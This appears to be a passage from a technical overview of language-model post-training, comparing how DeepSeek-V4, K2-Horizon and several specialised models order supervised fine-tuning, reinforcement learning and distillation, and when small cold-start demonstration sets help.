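DeepSeek has returned to SFT on one domain at a time, but with a separate model for each. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training experts in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert starts from the base model and goes through SFT on data from its own domain, then GRPO. A single model then learns from all the experts by distillation. The mathematics demonstrations prepare a model for RL on mathematics, so they do not need to transfer to code.

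DeepSeek trained the later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) with SFT, RL and distillation, again in that order, and made no new changes to the algorithms. It credits essentially all of the improvement to larger and more varied training tasks and environments. If that is right, the choice of training tasks and environments matters more for a strong model than the exact form of the supervised stage.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) applied SFT after RL in three of its six models, including the largest, which has 375 billion parameters. Two others had SFT and no RL, and the smallest had no SFT. Much of the SFT data came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and for most of the stage the team did not remove incorrect solutions. Yuan and colleagues warn about applying SFT after RL, though the danger presumably depends on how much the SFT changes the parameters.

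Small cold starts are now used mainly in specialised models. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, 405 of the 1,410 demonstrations cover operations research problems that the base model never solved, so RL alone had no correct solutions to reinforce. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gave a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model 3,000 demonstrations of long office tasks before RL, because the model rarely completed enough of a task to pass. But the RL stage rewarded the share of criteria that each attempt met, so partly successful attempts would have earned some reward even without the demonstrations.
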